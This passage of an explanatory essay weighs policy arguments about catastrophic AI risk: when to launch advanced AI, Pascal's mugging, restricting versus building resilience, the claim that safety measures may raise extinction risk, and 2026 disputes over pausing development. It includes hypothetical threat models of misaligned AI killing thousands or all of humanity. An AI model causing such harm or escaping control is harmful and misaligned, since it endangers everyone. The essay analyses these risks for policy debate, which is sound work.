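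People would also disagree about when to launch. According to Bostrom, the old and the sick have most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people can afford to wait for a safer machine. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher one. The people in charge of a launch might therefore take more risk than humanity as a whole should.

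### Pascal's mugging

Counting future people can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This is true only if extinction would mean the loss of at least ten quadrillion lives. Haggstrom, who is far more worried about AI than most sceptics, wrote in 2016 that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took that claim as a literal guide to policy.

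In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks a man for his wallet, which contains $100, and promises to return tomorrow with a quadrillion dollars. The man thinks there is one chance in a trillion that this is true. The expected value of the promise is then $1,000, so if he goes by expected value alone, he should hand over the wallet. If he thought the promise even less likely, the stranger could promise more. Most people think he should keep his money, though it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the calculation. Sceptics suspect a similar trick in the argument that extinction is so bad that any chance of it, however small, should dictate policy.

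Like Richards and colleagues' objection to infinite losses, this one doesn't apply if the risk is several per cent. A 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths among people already alive, which is serious even without counting quadrillions of possible descendants.

The decision to take a precaution should depend on how much it changes the risk. Even if the risk is 5%, a costly precaution that lowers it by a billionth of a percentage point is justified only if the stakes are enormous, whereas a policy that might lower it by half a point doesn't need stakes that large.

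Some sceptics will deny that anyone can know the risk is several per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or miss, and later measurements settled which. But while the estimate stood at 2%, the sensible response was to keep measuring and think about what to do if the news got worse, so the example doesn't support ignoring speculative risks. Measuring the risk from AI is harder, because some of the evidence may arrive only when the machines are dangerous.

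### Restriction and resilience

Governments could also try to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI by requiring licences, controlling chip exports, or banning open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it would make society more fragile.

Their main worry is that restrictions concentrate power. With fewer companies making models, more products would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Restrictions can also fail suddenly. If someone leaked a restricted model, a country that had relied on keeping it secret might have few other defences. And only employees of a few companies would have the access needed for the deepest safety research.

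They also object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to banning a technology because of one disputed forecast, but it can't rule out every precaution, since most safety rules restrict somebody who disagrees with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments could build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and help software developers use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Most such measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like. But they also favour encouraging competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these riskier measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

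Narayanan and Kapoor develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this may justify keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent that they do, because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They also note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking.

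These examples show that societies can adapt to dangerous knowledge, but they come from fields where people survived the early attacks and could repair their systems. Resilience is much less reassuring if the harm arrives everywhere before anyone can respond, and recovery is impossible if humanity goes extinct.

The objection is weaker against defences that work in advance. If laboratories check who orders dangerous genetic material, they may prevent an attack, however quickly it would have spread. Keeping nuclear weapons off computer networks may also prevent one. Restriction doesn't guarantee protection from a fast disaster either, since the company that built the cancer machine might well have had a licence.

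Governments can combine the two approaches. A few months' head start does little to keep a technology secret, but it could give a hospital the three months it needs to repair its software. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Combining the approaches is harder with open models, because a company can't recall one after releasing it.

Leaving companies alone doesn't necessarily spread power more widely either. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, points out that a company one year behind its rival stays about a year behind if progress is steady. If AI suddenly starts improving itself, the leader could pull ahead by the equivalent of many years. In that case, a shared limit on self-improvement might prevent a monopoly.

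Resilience also has a practical problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. It requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and the US government is bad at this. Restricting a handful of companies is easier, so a government may do that and neglect resilience.

### A climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) assume that AI threatens humanity's existence and argue that safety measures may increase that threat.

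Suppose a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk to improve her grip when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Falling now may break a few bones, but falling from much higher will kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, where "failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
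2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together, these claims imply that people shouldn't make AI safer, because a machine that has passed every safety check is the one people are most likely to make more powerful and connect to laboratories. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

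Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One is the optimist's, which denies that failure is certain because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and that near-perfect safety needs ever finer control, while causing damage needs hardly any. Even if AI's ability to protect people kept pace, on average, with its ability to harm them, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

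Others accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net might catch the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that ripples are easy to make by throwing a stone into a pond but very hard to cancel out, and that nothing brings back the dead. They do concede that some AI safeguards could be like handles fixed to the rock. The handles would help the climber get higher but would also give her something to grab as she fell, so they might be worth having.

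The remaining replies concern what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist will certainly blow up a town and a city, but someone can save a village that he plans to attack first. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the *first* attack worse. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but say the AI case is less clear because the early disaster might help prevent the later ones.

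A great deal depends on that last possibility. Suppose that without safeguards, a weak AI soon kills 10,000 people. There is then a probability *q* that developers carry on regardless and eventually build a machine that kills all 8 billion. With safeguards, the early disaster never happens, but there is a probability *f* that a powerful machine later kills everyone. Leaving out the safeguards costs fewer expected lives if

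10,000 + *q* × 8 billion < *f* × 8 billion.

The 10,000 deaths make almost no difference to this comparison, so leaving out the safeguards is better only if *q* is less than *f*. If failure is certain (*f* = 1), leaving out the safeguards is better if there is any real chance that the early disaster would stop the developers. If safeguards would reduce *f* to 10%, leaving them out is better only if the early disaster would stop the developers more than 90% of the time.

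Cappelen and colleagues say that certainty is not essential, and the inequality partly supports them. But if *f* is much below 1, they need to be very confident that a small disaster would make people stop. That fits badly with their doubts about how well people learn from failure. People might learn well enough to make powerful AI safe, but otherwise they will go back to building it, like the climber who gets up after a fall and starts again. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the argument applies to each new climb, so she should never get any chalk. But withholding chalk keeps her near the ground only if she can't climb high without it, and developers may well be able to build powerful AI without making it safe.

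A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Some safety work makes AI more attractive to customers and investors without removing the worst dangers, and so brings more powerful systems sooner. Cappelen and colleagues mention this possibility. Similarly, in Binder's model, selfish developers with better safety techniques might take risks they would otherwise have avoided. This is a reason to choose safety work carefully. It could also be a reason to stop developing more powerful systems altogether, and Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might support bans on some AI research or restrictions on hardware.

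### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

Delay became a matter of public dispute in 2026. Early in the year, Haggstrom accused Amodei and Bostrom of arguing for full speed ahead. Amodei had just published a long essay on the dangers of AI, but he still insisted on developing it further and ended with the words "We have no time to lose". In September, Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Later that month, President Trump took the opposite position, vowing never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

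Opponents of slowing AI development can find plenty of support in Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or, if the rules exempted national security, to the military. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during a pause and cause a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when it mattered. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require something close to a global police state.

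These problems are much worse for some kinds of pause than for others. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends when a rival catches up. Such a pause may therefore be very short when several companies are close together. Coordination of the kind Amodei wants could make it longer, but would also need a way to detect cheating. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as machines improve.

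Bostrom favours moving quickly until the dangerous machine is nearly ready and then being prepared to pause, probably for months or a few years. Researchers would learn most at that stage because they could study the actual machine. In his model of safety testing, people do best if they decide when to launch based on test results rather than fixing a date in advance. A government can't follow that policy if it has promised never to slow AI down or has banned it forever.
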